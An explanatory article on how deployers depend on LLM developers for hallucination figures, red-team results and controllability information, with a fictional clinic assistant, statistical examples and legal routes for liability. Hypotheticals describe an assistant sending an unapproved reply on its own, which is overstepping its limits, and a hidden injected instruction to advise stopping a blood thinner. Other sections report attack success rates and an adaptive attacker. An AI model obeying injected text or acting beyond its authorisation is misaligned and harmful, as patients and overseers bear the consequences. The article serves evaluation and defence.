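# What developers of large language models tell deployers about hallucination, red teaming and controllability, and who is liable when a system fails

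## Why does a deployer depend on the developer's test results?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to the text it receives. Training a capable one costs more than most organisations can spend, so hospitals, banks and law firms mostly build on models that another company has trained. They usually reach the model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The company that trains the model and supplies it to others is the developer. The organisation that uses it in its own product or service is the deployer, and the person who uses the system or receives its output is the end user.

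Real supply chains often have more links than that. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) counts six roles, including data providers, infrastructure companies and intermediaries. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models (train them further) on their own legal data. The EU AI Act uses the term "downstream provider" for a company that builds an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model.

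A fictional group of clinics has built an assistant on a bought-in model. Patients write to the clinics through an online portal. The assistant reads each message, looks up the patient's record and any attached documents, and drafts a reply, which a clinician is supposed to check and approve before it goes out. It drafts 10,000 replies a month. The figures for the clinics are also invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) drew on three months of messages at Stanford Health Care. After cleaning, the data contained 146,681 cases with a patient's question, an AI draft and the clinician's final reply, or nearly 50,000 a month.

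The clinics built the assistant themselves, so they would normally count as both downstream provider and deployer. If they had bought a finished product from the maker of their records software, a vendor would stand between them and the developer, and they would probably know less. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) points out that packaging a model into software for resale further obscures how the model was made, and that the people selling the software do not necessarily understand how it works.

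### What each party can see

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot in which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and its own knowledge base. Each organisation typically sees and controls only the part it manages.

The developer knows about the model's training, the internal tests (published or not) and the failures that customers report. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a system for screening job applicants. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they argue that developers have more technical know-how, data, computing power, means to run evaluations and bargaining power than companies downstream can typically match. Liao and Vaughan (2023) note in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that an application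 builder may have only API access, and developers often withhold the make-up of the training data. But Liao and Vaughan also stress that nobody, including the model's creators, can fully anticipate what a model will do with a given input until they see it respond.

Having many customers helps the developer most with rare failures. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error once in every 20,000 replies. The clinics, which get 10,000 replies a month, would encounter it about six times a year, with a 60% chance of not encountering it in any given month. Across a thousand customers of that size, it would occur about 6,000 times a year. The developer learns of these cases only if somebody notices and reports them, and it may have promised its health-care customers not to read their traffic. But even if only a small share were reported, the developer would see a pattern, whereas the clinics would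 see a few isolated incidents.

The clinics might not see even those. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation, published by Biro and colleagues in 2025, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician addressed all four, yet 90% of the group called the drafts trustworthy. The study was small and its errors were planted, so the miss rate in daily work could be higher or lower. If the same rate held at the clinics, their reviewers would catch about two of the six dangerous drafts each year.

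Software can do some of the checking, but not yet well enough to close the gap. Chen and colleagues had a language model look for errors in Stanford's drafts and compared its findings with a physician's on 100 messages. Its detailed error labels matched the physician's exactly in 33 cases, and in 50 once the checker could also consult similar past exchanges. (The physician found errors in 57 of the 100 drafts. That is no guide to how often such drafts go wrong, because the researchers chose half the sample from messages in which the checker had already flagged an error.)

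Responses can also change when a developer updates its model, and Liao and Vaughan observe that developers often do not explain what changed. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of six generative AI services as of November 2025 and found that all six allowed the provider to change the service without notice. The clinics' test results from March may therefore not apply to the model they are using in June.

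The clinics know much that the developer does not, including the task, who their patients are, which documents and tools they have attached to the model, and what the consequences of a mistake would be. Some responses are wrong only in that context. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, evaluators found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 AI responses. One response expanded "FGC" in a clinical note as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". Another flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though it is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A developer testing a general model would probably not have thought to check for either error.

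The system a deployer builds around the model can matter too. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from the tool built into Epic, a widely used records system, with drafts from two set-ups run by the Mayo Clinic. In the Mayo set-ups, one model fetched information from the hospital's records and its radiation oncology database, and a second (GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro) wrote the reply. Six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages on a five-point scale without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, and those from the two Mayo set-ups averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts and records around it, and it did not establish clinical safety. Neither OpenAI nor Google could have supplied these results, because neither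 had the hospital's records or its patients' questions.

So the clinics have to test their own assistant whatever the developer publishes. But they depend on the developer to tell them about rare failures, weaknesses that only expensive testing reveals, and any changes.

### Hallucination, red teaming and controllability

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Testers measure it by giving the model questions or documents and counting the answers that contain such statements. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots on the web, separates errors of factuality, where the content is false, outdated or impossible to verify, from errors of faithfulness, where the output contradicts or departs from what the user asked or supplied. At the clinics, a patient asks how much of her blood pressure medicine to take after missing a day, and the draft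 names a dose that appears neither in her record nor in any guideline. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) lists incorrect doses as a form of medical hallucination. The wrong dose reads as fluently as the right one would, so a clinician in a hurry can easily approve it.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or system fail or cause harm. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the failure they sought, counted in a stated way. For an assistant that reads other people's documents, the main concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in those documents to divert the model from its task. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that imported clinical notes could carry such instructions. At the clinics, a patient uploads a letter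 that appears to come from another practice. It contains an instruction to advise stopping a blood thinner, written in white type that is invisible on the page, and the assistant includes that advice in its draft. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94.4% of injection attempts against commercial models succeeded in simulated dialogues.

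Controllability is how reliably a model does what its deployer has authorised, stays within set limits, and can be corrected or stopped. It matters most once a model can act as well as write. Goh and colleagues give the example of a hospital discharge assistant that may prepare changes to a patient's medication but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list. The fictional clinics have a similar rule that the assistant may draft replies but only a clinician may send them. One evening the assistant uses its access to the portal to send a reply that nobody has approved. If the reply is accurate, a hallucination test would have found nothing wrong with it. The failures can also overlap, since a poisoned document could have prompted the assistant to send the message.

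### Why a developer might not disclose what it finds

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) discusses this dependence in its survey of open safety problems. Developers are "technically best equipped to detect and mitigate safety issues" because they have money and privileged access to their own systems. According to the survey, however, it is unclear how much incentive they have to disclose those issues, especially if disclosure could harm their business.

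This claim is narrower than an accusation of concealment. Anwar and colleagues give no count of faults that developers found and withheld, and an outsider would struggle to produce one. But a short list of known failures is hard for the clinics to interpret, because the developer might have a very good model, might have barely looked for failures, or might have found many and published only a few.

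Developers also have commercial reasons to disclose faults. Candid figures may win over careful buyers, and a developer whose customers discover a serious fault themselves may lose more than if it had reported the fault. The second reason matters only where customers are likely to discover the fault, though, and if an error occurs once in 20,000 replies, most of them would see a handful of cases at best. There are also legitimate reasons to withhold information. A full account of a working attack would help other attackers, and Punzi and colleagues accept that protecting trade secrets can be a proportionate reason for withholding information, even though it leaves downstream companies without all the information they need.

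Anwar and colleagues suggest that deployers could take some of the responsibility by telling users about the model's limitations or by running evaluations before agreeing to deploy it. The clinics can run evaluations, within the limits already described, but they can pass on the developer's warnings only if they have received them. EU law requires developers to give downstream providers some documentation because, according to the European Commission's text of *Recital 101*, those companies need "a good understanding of the models and their capabilities".

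### The legal routes when something goes wrong

If the patient receives the invented dose and falls ill, she may have a claim, and the clinics may want to recover their own losses from the developer. The details vary by country, but the same few legal routes are available almost everywhere.

The clinics would look first to their contract with the developer. A warranty is a seller's promise about the quality of what it supplies, such as that a model's error rate will stay below a stated figure, and a buyer can generally claim on it without showing that anyone was careless. Developers tend to promise little. The terms of all six services in *Terms of (Ab)Use* disclaimed warranties, and none described the quality of the service. Those appear to be consumer terms, and a clinic group with good lawyers might get better ones, although it would have less bargaining power than the developer.

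Misrepresentation is a false statement that leads someone to sign a contract. If the developer quoted a wrong hallucination rate and the clinics relied on it when they bought the model, the clinics may be able to undo the contract or recover their losses. Their remedies depend largely on whether the developer lied, was careless, or honestly believed the figure.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. A negligence claim does not require a contract, so the patient could try to sue the clinics, the developer or both.

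In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant argues that missing or inadequate information about a product's risks caused harm. If a developer knew that its model garbled doses and told nobody, it is at fault for not warning, even if nobody could have built a better model at the time. Depending on the country, the claim falls under negligence, product liability or both.

Strict product liability covers harm caused by a defective product, without proof of fault. It was long uncertain whether software counted as a product, but a new EU directive expressly covers software and AI, and companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The directive compensates personal injury and damage to property used for both private and professional purposes, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The right to compensation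 belongs to injured individuals, so the patient could rely on it but the clinic group could not. The directive applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, Product Law Perspective (2026) notes. Developers update their models often, so whether the directive covers a model already in use may depend on which updates count as substantial.

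## What does a published hallucination rate measure?

A hallucination rate is the number of false answers a model gives divided by the number of questions, claims or replies. Developers and benchmark publishers choose different denominators, so two published rates often measure very different things.

### What the rate divides by

Suppose the clinics put the same 1,000 factual questions to two models. Model A answers 500 correctly and 100 wrongly, and abstains on the other 400, meaning it declines to answer or replies that it does not know. Model B answers 700 correctly and 250 wrongly, and abstains on 50. Those counts can produce three different rates.

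| Wrong answers as a share of | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | wrong ÷ (right + wrong + abstained) | 10% | 25% |
| attempted answers | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 16.7% | 26.3% |
| questions not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 20% | 83.3% |

Model B's hallucination rate is 1.6 times model A's if the clinics calculate it over attempted answers, and more than four times model A's if they calculate it over the questions that each model failed to answer correctly.

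The clinics can use the share of all questions to estimate how many false answers to expect from a given number of questions, and the share of attempts to judge how far to trust an answer. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly measures only how often the model guesses when it does not have the right answer, and this rate can rise while the model improves. Suppose model C answers 900 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and abstains on 40. It gives fewer false answers than model A, and its answers are more trustworthy, yet its rate on this last measure is 60%, three times model A's.

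Some of the most quoted hallucination rates for current models use the narrow measure. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes one such test, AA-Omniscience, on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Each model answers 3,000 open-ended questions once and without tools. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, with a hallucination rate of 11% and an overall score of 54. If the overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the hallucination rate must be the share of wrong answers among the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly. Eleven per cent of that 42% is a little under 5% of all questions, and subtracting this from 58 gives 54 within rounding. If Carbon had got 11% of all questions wrong, its score would have been 47.

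GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model released in November 2026, has a rate of 59% on this test, and its smaller sibling GPT-6.2 Sol has 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A hurried buyer could take 59% to mean that Astra gets most things wrong. In fact only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly. The published figures for Claude Opus 5.5, which Astra beats on accuracy, imply that Opus gets about 65% right, so Astra's wrong answers can make up at most about a fifth of all questions. (Fable 5.2's lead in accuracy is no guide to how often it guesses.)

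Anthropic has instead reported results as shares of all questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests in which the model answers from memory and graders mark each answer correct, incorrect or uncertain. On one set, 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview was correct on 60.1% of questions and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The table below converts between the definitions to fill in the figures the publishers left out, with rounding.

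| Model and test | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, AA-Omniscience | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience | 58% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, AA-Omniscience | 65% | 17% | 21% | 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 31% | 68% |

The Mythos row comes from a different and perhaps harder set of questions, so it does not show that Mythos Preview is worse than the others. The AA-Omniscience rows can be compared with each other. In those rows, the Gemini models make far fewer false statements than Opus 5.5, whichever definition the clinics prefer, but they also answer fewer questions correctly.

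Journalists also confuse these numbers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on the overall score, which runs from −100 to +100 and rewards knowledge as well as caution. On the hallucination rate, it came second to Argon, an earlier Google model, at 4%. Yet the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate.

### Errors per claim and errors per reply

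A question with one short answer is convenient for testing, but the clinics' drafts are longer. A reply about blood pressure medicine might name the drug, the dose, the interval, a side effect and the date of the next appointment. If each of those five claims has a 0.8% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that the reply contains at least one error is 1 − 0.992⁵, or 3.9%. At 10,000 drafts a month, about 390 would contain an error. With ten claims per reply, the chance would be 7.7%.

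Errors are rarely independent. If the assistant opens the wrong patient's record, four claims in the same draft may be false, so the same number of false claims affects fewer drafts than it would if errors were independent. Converting between per-claim and per-draft rates therefore gives only a rough estimate, which customers don't need if the developer publishes both rates.

In 2025, OpenAI published both a per-claim and a per-reply error rate for GPT-5.2. According to the news site Aigazine's account of the system card, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. The corresponding rates were 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. If errors were independent, the GPT-5.2 rates would fit replies of seven or eight claims. The true number of claims per reply could well be higher, because the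 5.8% leaves out replies with only minor errors.

The size of an improvement also depends on the unit of measurement. The newer model made 47% fewer false claims and gave 34% fewer faulty replies than GPT-5.1. Compared with GPT-5, the reductions were 27% and 21%. A sales team could truthfully quote any of these four percentages for the same release.

OpenAI's more recent cards use another kind of sample. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error and had the new model answer them. It counted how many replies contained any error and how many repeated the reported one. OpenAI charts the results and warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in ordinary use because these conversations are unusually prone to error. It used the same kind of test for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). These results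 therefore can't be compared with the 5.8% for GPT-5.2 to establish a trend.

The test can support a comparison between models on hard cases, and OpenAI concludes that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even that comparison may favour the newer model. The sample consists of cases in which older models failed, and some of those failures happened by chance, so a new model of equal quality would avoid some of them. The size of this effect depends on how many of the reports concerned GPT-5.6 Sol.

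Some announcements compare models without giving a hallucination rate. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports OpenAI's claim that Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra set up for lawyers, made 95% fewer material hallucinations per assignment than Claude Opus 5.5. That could mean a fall from two per assignment to one per ten assignments, or from one per five assignments to one per hundred. A law firm would check its drafts differently in the two cases. Tom's Hardware reports a similar claim from Google, that Carbon reduces unsupported claims by more than Argon did, also without a starting figure.

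No hallucination rate counts what a reply leaves out. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 Sol as a coding agent, it scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of questions about software because it more often omitted key facts. Draft instructions for taking a tablet would pass most hallucination tests even if they didn't mention the one drug the patient must not take with it.

### Memory, supplied documents and web search

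AA-Omniscience and 100Q-Hard test how well a model recalls what it learned in training, without documents or a search tool. That is a fair test of a chatbot that people use as an encyclopaedia, but the clinics' assistant looks up the patient's record and any attachments before it writes.

For the assistant, faithfulness to the material supplied matters more. Testers measure it by giving the model a document, asking for a summary or an answer, and checking each claim against the text. A faithful draft will be wrong if the record is out of date, for example if it lists a dose that the hospital changed last week. A draft that adds a correct fact from memory is unfaithful even though the fact is true, and a clinician who checks the record will find no support for it. A recall test could hardly have predicted the misreading of "FGC" in the African primary care study, since a model can know what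 an abbreviation stands for and still misread it in a particular note.

GDP.pdf, part of the Artificial Analysis suite, comes closer to this kind of work. It has 100 tasks in ten fields, and in each the model answers from a long PDF. A grader checks the answer against a list of requirements, and the model gets credit only if it meets all of them. The result is useful to a buyer, but it is not a hallucination rate, because an answer that invents nothing can still fail by leaving out something required.

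Web search introduces other errors. The model may find an unreliable page, misread a good one, not search when it should, or be unable to search and not mention it. OpenAI tests for the last of these by giving the model a task that would normally need a search, making the search tool unavailable, and counting the final answers that do not acknowledge the problem. In the OpenAI card, GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting. For the clinics, the equivalent would be a draft that reads as though the assistant had consulted the patient's record when the connection to the records system was down.

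Two results for GPT-6.2 Astra show how much these conditions matter. When it answers from memory and lacks the right answer, it guesses 59% of the time, against 50% for Opus 5.5. On legal assignments, by OpenAI's count, it produces a twentieth as many material hallucinations. According to Mint, Astra for Law combines the model with a legal search index and special instructions, so the second result applies to the whole system. The two results are compatible, but the clinics could not learn from either how the model behaves with their records attached.

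The reasoning setting also matters. Many current models can spend more computation on an answer, at a higher price to the buyer. Artificial Analysis measured the GPT-6.2 models at maximum effort. The OpenAI card reports that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on error-prone conversations is especially large at very low settings. If the clinics run the assistant at a low setting to keep replies fast, a rate measured at maximum effort may not apply to them.

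### Who decides what is false

Checking thousands of answers by hand for every new model would be slow, so testers usually use another language model, called a grader. For questions with a known answer, the grader checks whether the tested model's reply matches a reference answer. Artificial Analysis uses such an "equality checker" for HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge. For work based on documents, the grader compares claims with the source text or with a list of requirements. Open conversation has no reference, so the grader has to find its own evidence. Aigazine reports that the grader in the GPT-5.2 tests had access to the web.

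Each grading arrangement is prone to different errors. A grader with a reference answer may reject "1,500 micrograms" because the reference is "1.5 mg", or may mark a correct reply as false because the reference is out of date. A grader checking a claim against a long document may overlook the sentence that supports it. A grader that searches the web may rely on an inaccurate page, and it needs a rule, set in advance, for whether a claim counts as false when it finds no page to check it against. Under any of these arrangements, a hedged answer such as "Probably 50 mg, but check with your doctor" could count as an attempt or as an abstention, and that choice changes the rate under every definition in the first table.

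A score can also depend on the length of the replies. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI scores against lists of criteria, can reward longer replies because they have more chances to satisfy a criterion. In its card, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI also had to revise Astra's published HealthBench results in September 2026, almost three weeks after release, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. HealthBench measures the quality of advice, not hallucination, but reply length and configuration errors can also affect the results of a hallucination test.

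Grader error does most damage when the true rate is low. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are false, and the grader catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. In 10,000 claims it will flag 80 of the 100 false ones and 198 of the 9,900 true ones. The published rate would be 2.8%, almost three times the real one, and about seven in ten of the flagged claims would be correct. Testers can undo the distortion if they have people check a sample of the grader's verdicts:

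true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (2.78% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 1%.

The formula implies that when a grader flags 0.8% of claims as false, its false alarm rate cannot be much above 0.8%, but it could have missed any number of errors. A grader that missed three quarters of all false claims and raised no false alarms would report 0.8% when the true rate was 3.2%. This possibility should be taken seriously in medicine, because the error labels from Chen and colleagues' checker matched the physician's on at most half of the Stanford messages. A buyer therefore needs to know how well the grader agreed with human experts on the same kind of material, one of several details that system cards often omit.

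### How many answers did the testers check?

Even with a perfect grader, a rate from a sample is only an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the test, 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. For a proportion p from n independent answers, the margin on each side is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of 3,000 questions correctly, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Its hallucination rate of 11% is calculated only from the roughly 1,260 questions it did not answer correctly, and has a margin of 1.7 points. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly, so its hallucination rate of 59% is calculated from at most about 1,050 questions and has a margin of at least 3 points. The four-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol could therefore easily be due to chance, but the nine-point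 rise from GPT-6 Astra's 50% is too large to dismiss as chance.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of the error rate. If a clinician checks 200 of the assistant's drafts and finds errors in eight, the estimate is 4%, and a suitable 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to nearly 8%. In a month of 10,000 drafts, that range corresponds to between about 200 and almost 800 drafts with errors.

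A test that finds no errors needs a different calculation, because the formula above would give a margin of zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. When p is small, this limit is very close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, finding no errors in 300 outputs supports an error rate below 1%.

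Under this rule, testers must check about 300,000 outputs and find no errors to support a rate below 1 in 100,000, the rate that the medical software company Pieces Technologies advertised. If they find one error, they must check about 474,000 outputs in total. At 10,000 replies a month, the clinics would take two and a half years to collect 300,000. To rule out that the dangerous error occurs as often as once in 20,000 replies, testers would have to check 60,000 replies without finding it.

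Those totals assume that the checkers catch every error. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. If reviewers missed that share, 300,000 outputs without a reported error would support only a rate below 3 in 100,000, and supporting the original claim would take 900,000. The outputs must also be varied enough to count as independent. For example, 100,000 appointment reminders would provide very little evidence about how often a system gets doses wrong.

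### Does scoring teach models to guess?

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that the way models are tested contributes to hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) summarises their argument that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty.

A model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast body of text whose statements aren't labelled true or false. It learns spelling reliably because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday doesn't, so if the training text barely mentions it, the model can only produce a plausible date. Mint's *OpenAI admits GPT-5 hallucinates* gives OpenAI's example of an earlier model that produced three different wrong answers when asked for the title of an author's dissertation.

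Later training could teach the model to abstain when it is uncertain. But most benchmarks count only correct answers, and OpenAI compares them to a multiple-choice exam in which a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn a mark. A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 of a mark on average by guessing. Developers who compete on such benchmarks will tend to choose models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to penalise confident errors more heavily than abstentions and to give some credit for expressing uncertainty.

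If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention earns zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k ÷ (1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty. Model B beats model A by 70 to 50 on plain accuracy and by 45 to 40 with a one-point penalty, but model A scores higher once the penalty exceeds one and a third points.

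AA-Omniscience's overall score already deducts a point for each wrong answer. In its broader Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Under that formula, model A scores higher, by 9.0 points to 7.8. The company's two scores therefore rank the models in opposite orders.

OpenAI's models have not become more cautious on this test: more than a year after the company published the argument by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-6 Astra. This is awkward for the argument but does not refute it, since a 5% weight in one index is a weak incentive and most of the other tests in that index still give credit only for success. It does suggest that adding a hallucination score to a leaderboard is not enough to make models more cautious. Google's Argon shows that a developer can produce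 a model that seldom guesses, whatever the leaderboards reward.

Argon's caution may also lower its accuracy, which is only 48%. Carbon gets 58% of the questions right, and its wrong answers rose from about 2% of all questions to about 5%. Many buyers would accept that trade. No single penalty for wrong answers is right for everyone, so one leaderboard cannot represent every use. This seems the most serious practical objection to the proposal. For a question about a dose, the clinics might want the assistant to abstain unless it is 99% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 points. When a patient asks where to park, they would rather have a decent guess.

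A penalty also works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. If the training text repeats a medical myth often enough, a model may be confident enough in it to pass any threshold. The exam analogy fits short questions better than long documents. On Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, one material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces a submission's score on the main measure to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But the submission must also meet every requirement in the brief, so a model that leaves out a required fact because it is unsure fails too, and would lose nothing by guessing instead.

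## What does a red-team report show, and what can it not show?

A hallucination test consists of questions that people might ask in good faith. Red teamers assume that someone wants the system to fail, and their results depend on who attacked it, what access they had and how long they tried.

### How an exercise runs

Suppose the clinics hire a security firm to attack their assistant before patients use it. The firm and the clinics must first agree on which harm to look for. "Unsafe output" is too vague to score, but two people could agree on whether a draft told a patient to stop a medicine because of an uploaded document, against the patient's own record.

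The testers may be the developer's own staff, a contractor, a public body or another model trained to attack. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient. The UK's AI Security Institute and two other outside testers, the evaluation group METR and Frontier Design, examined the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But developers set the conditions for outside testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Claude Fable 5.1, says that external evaluators must now leave on the company's blocking classifiers, which are filters that intercept requests in dangerous fields such as cyberattacks. One of 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, by Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026),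 said that OpenAI had banned their lab from its API because the lab's red teaming broke the usage terms.

Some testers get the same interface as customers, and others get a version with the filters off. OpenAI left its production safeguards off when it tested GPT-6 Astra for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. Such a test measures the model alone, while a test with every safeguard on measures the developer's finished product. A deployer that builds its own software on the API needs to find out which of those safeguards it will receive.

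The testers then attack for an agreed time, and a person or a grading model decides which attempts succeeded. After the developer or deployer fixes the problems, the testers repeat the old attacks and ought to try new ones, since the fix may block only the earlier wording. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds against Astra and also tested it with its latest automated attackers. In its fixed set of jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied none of Astra's training data.

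### Counting successful attacks

The per-attempt attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. A scenario is one task combined with one harmful goal, and the per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Testers may also report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts, such as 15.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

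1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 0.5% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of getting through.

Attempts are often far from independent. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is still 0.5% per attempt, but after 200 attempts the attacker will almost certainly have broken the weak scenario and none of the others, so the success rate is 10% rather than the 63% expected from independent attempts. The effect is milder in real results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got past that model 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

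The formula can also understate the danger when it uses the first attempt's success rate, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

The rate the clinics need depends on the threat. If 20 documents with hidden instructions reach the assistant each month from unconnected senders, and each has a 0.5% chance of working, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one will work in a month and a 70% chance over a year. If one person keeps resubmitting documents to the same patient's file, the rate after many attempts at a single scenario is a better guide.

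An attack success rate based on few scenarios is imprecise, even with many attempts at each. VentureBeat reports on attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios for this kind of test in September. If the earlier test also had 14, the 95% confidence interval around 78.6% runs from about 49% to 95%.

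### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun and tests every model the same way, but it becomes less informative as developers learn to block those attacks, because their models may remain vulnerable to variations. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security, and supplements them with Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it runs. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against the new models.

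Gray Swan has since built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The older version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% against Claude Fable 5.1. The stronger version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. A buyer who had picked Opus 5 as the more robust model from the older results would have seen it do worse than Fable 5.1 in the newer ones, though neither model had changed.

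Anthropic considers these conditions far more favourable than a real attacker would have, because Shade practised on the test scenarios and could fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. That assessment seems fair for a stranger attacking the clinics' home-made assistant. It is less reassuring for a widely sold product, because an attacker could buy a copy and practise on it.

### Prompt injection results from Anthropic and OpenAI

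Both companies published prompt injection results in September 2026. In the table, "probes" are software that checks what a model reads and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. The Gray Swan set is a fixed collection of attacks from public competitions, covering coding, the use of software tools and graphical interfaces.

| Model and setting | Safeguards against injection | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Success after all attempts |
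|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan set | no probes | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan set | on | 15 | charted only | 8.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older Shade | no probes | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older Shade | probes | 200 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger Shade | no probes | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger Shade | probes | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
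| Fable 5.1, graphical interface, Shade | same result with or without probes | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, web browser | no probes | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
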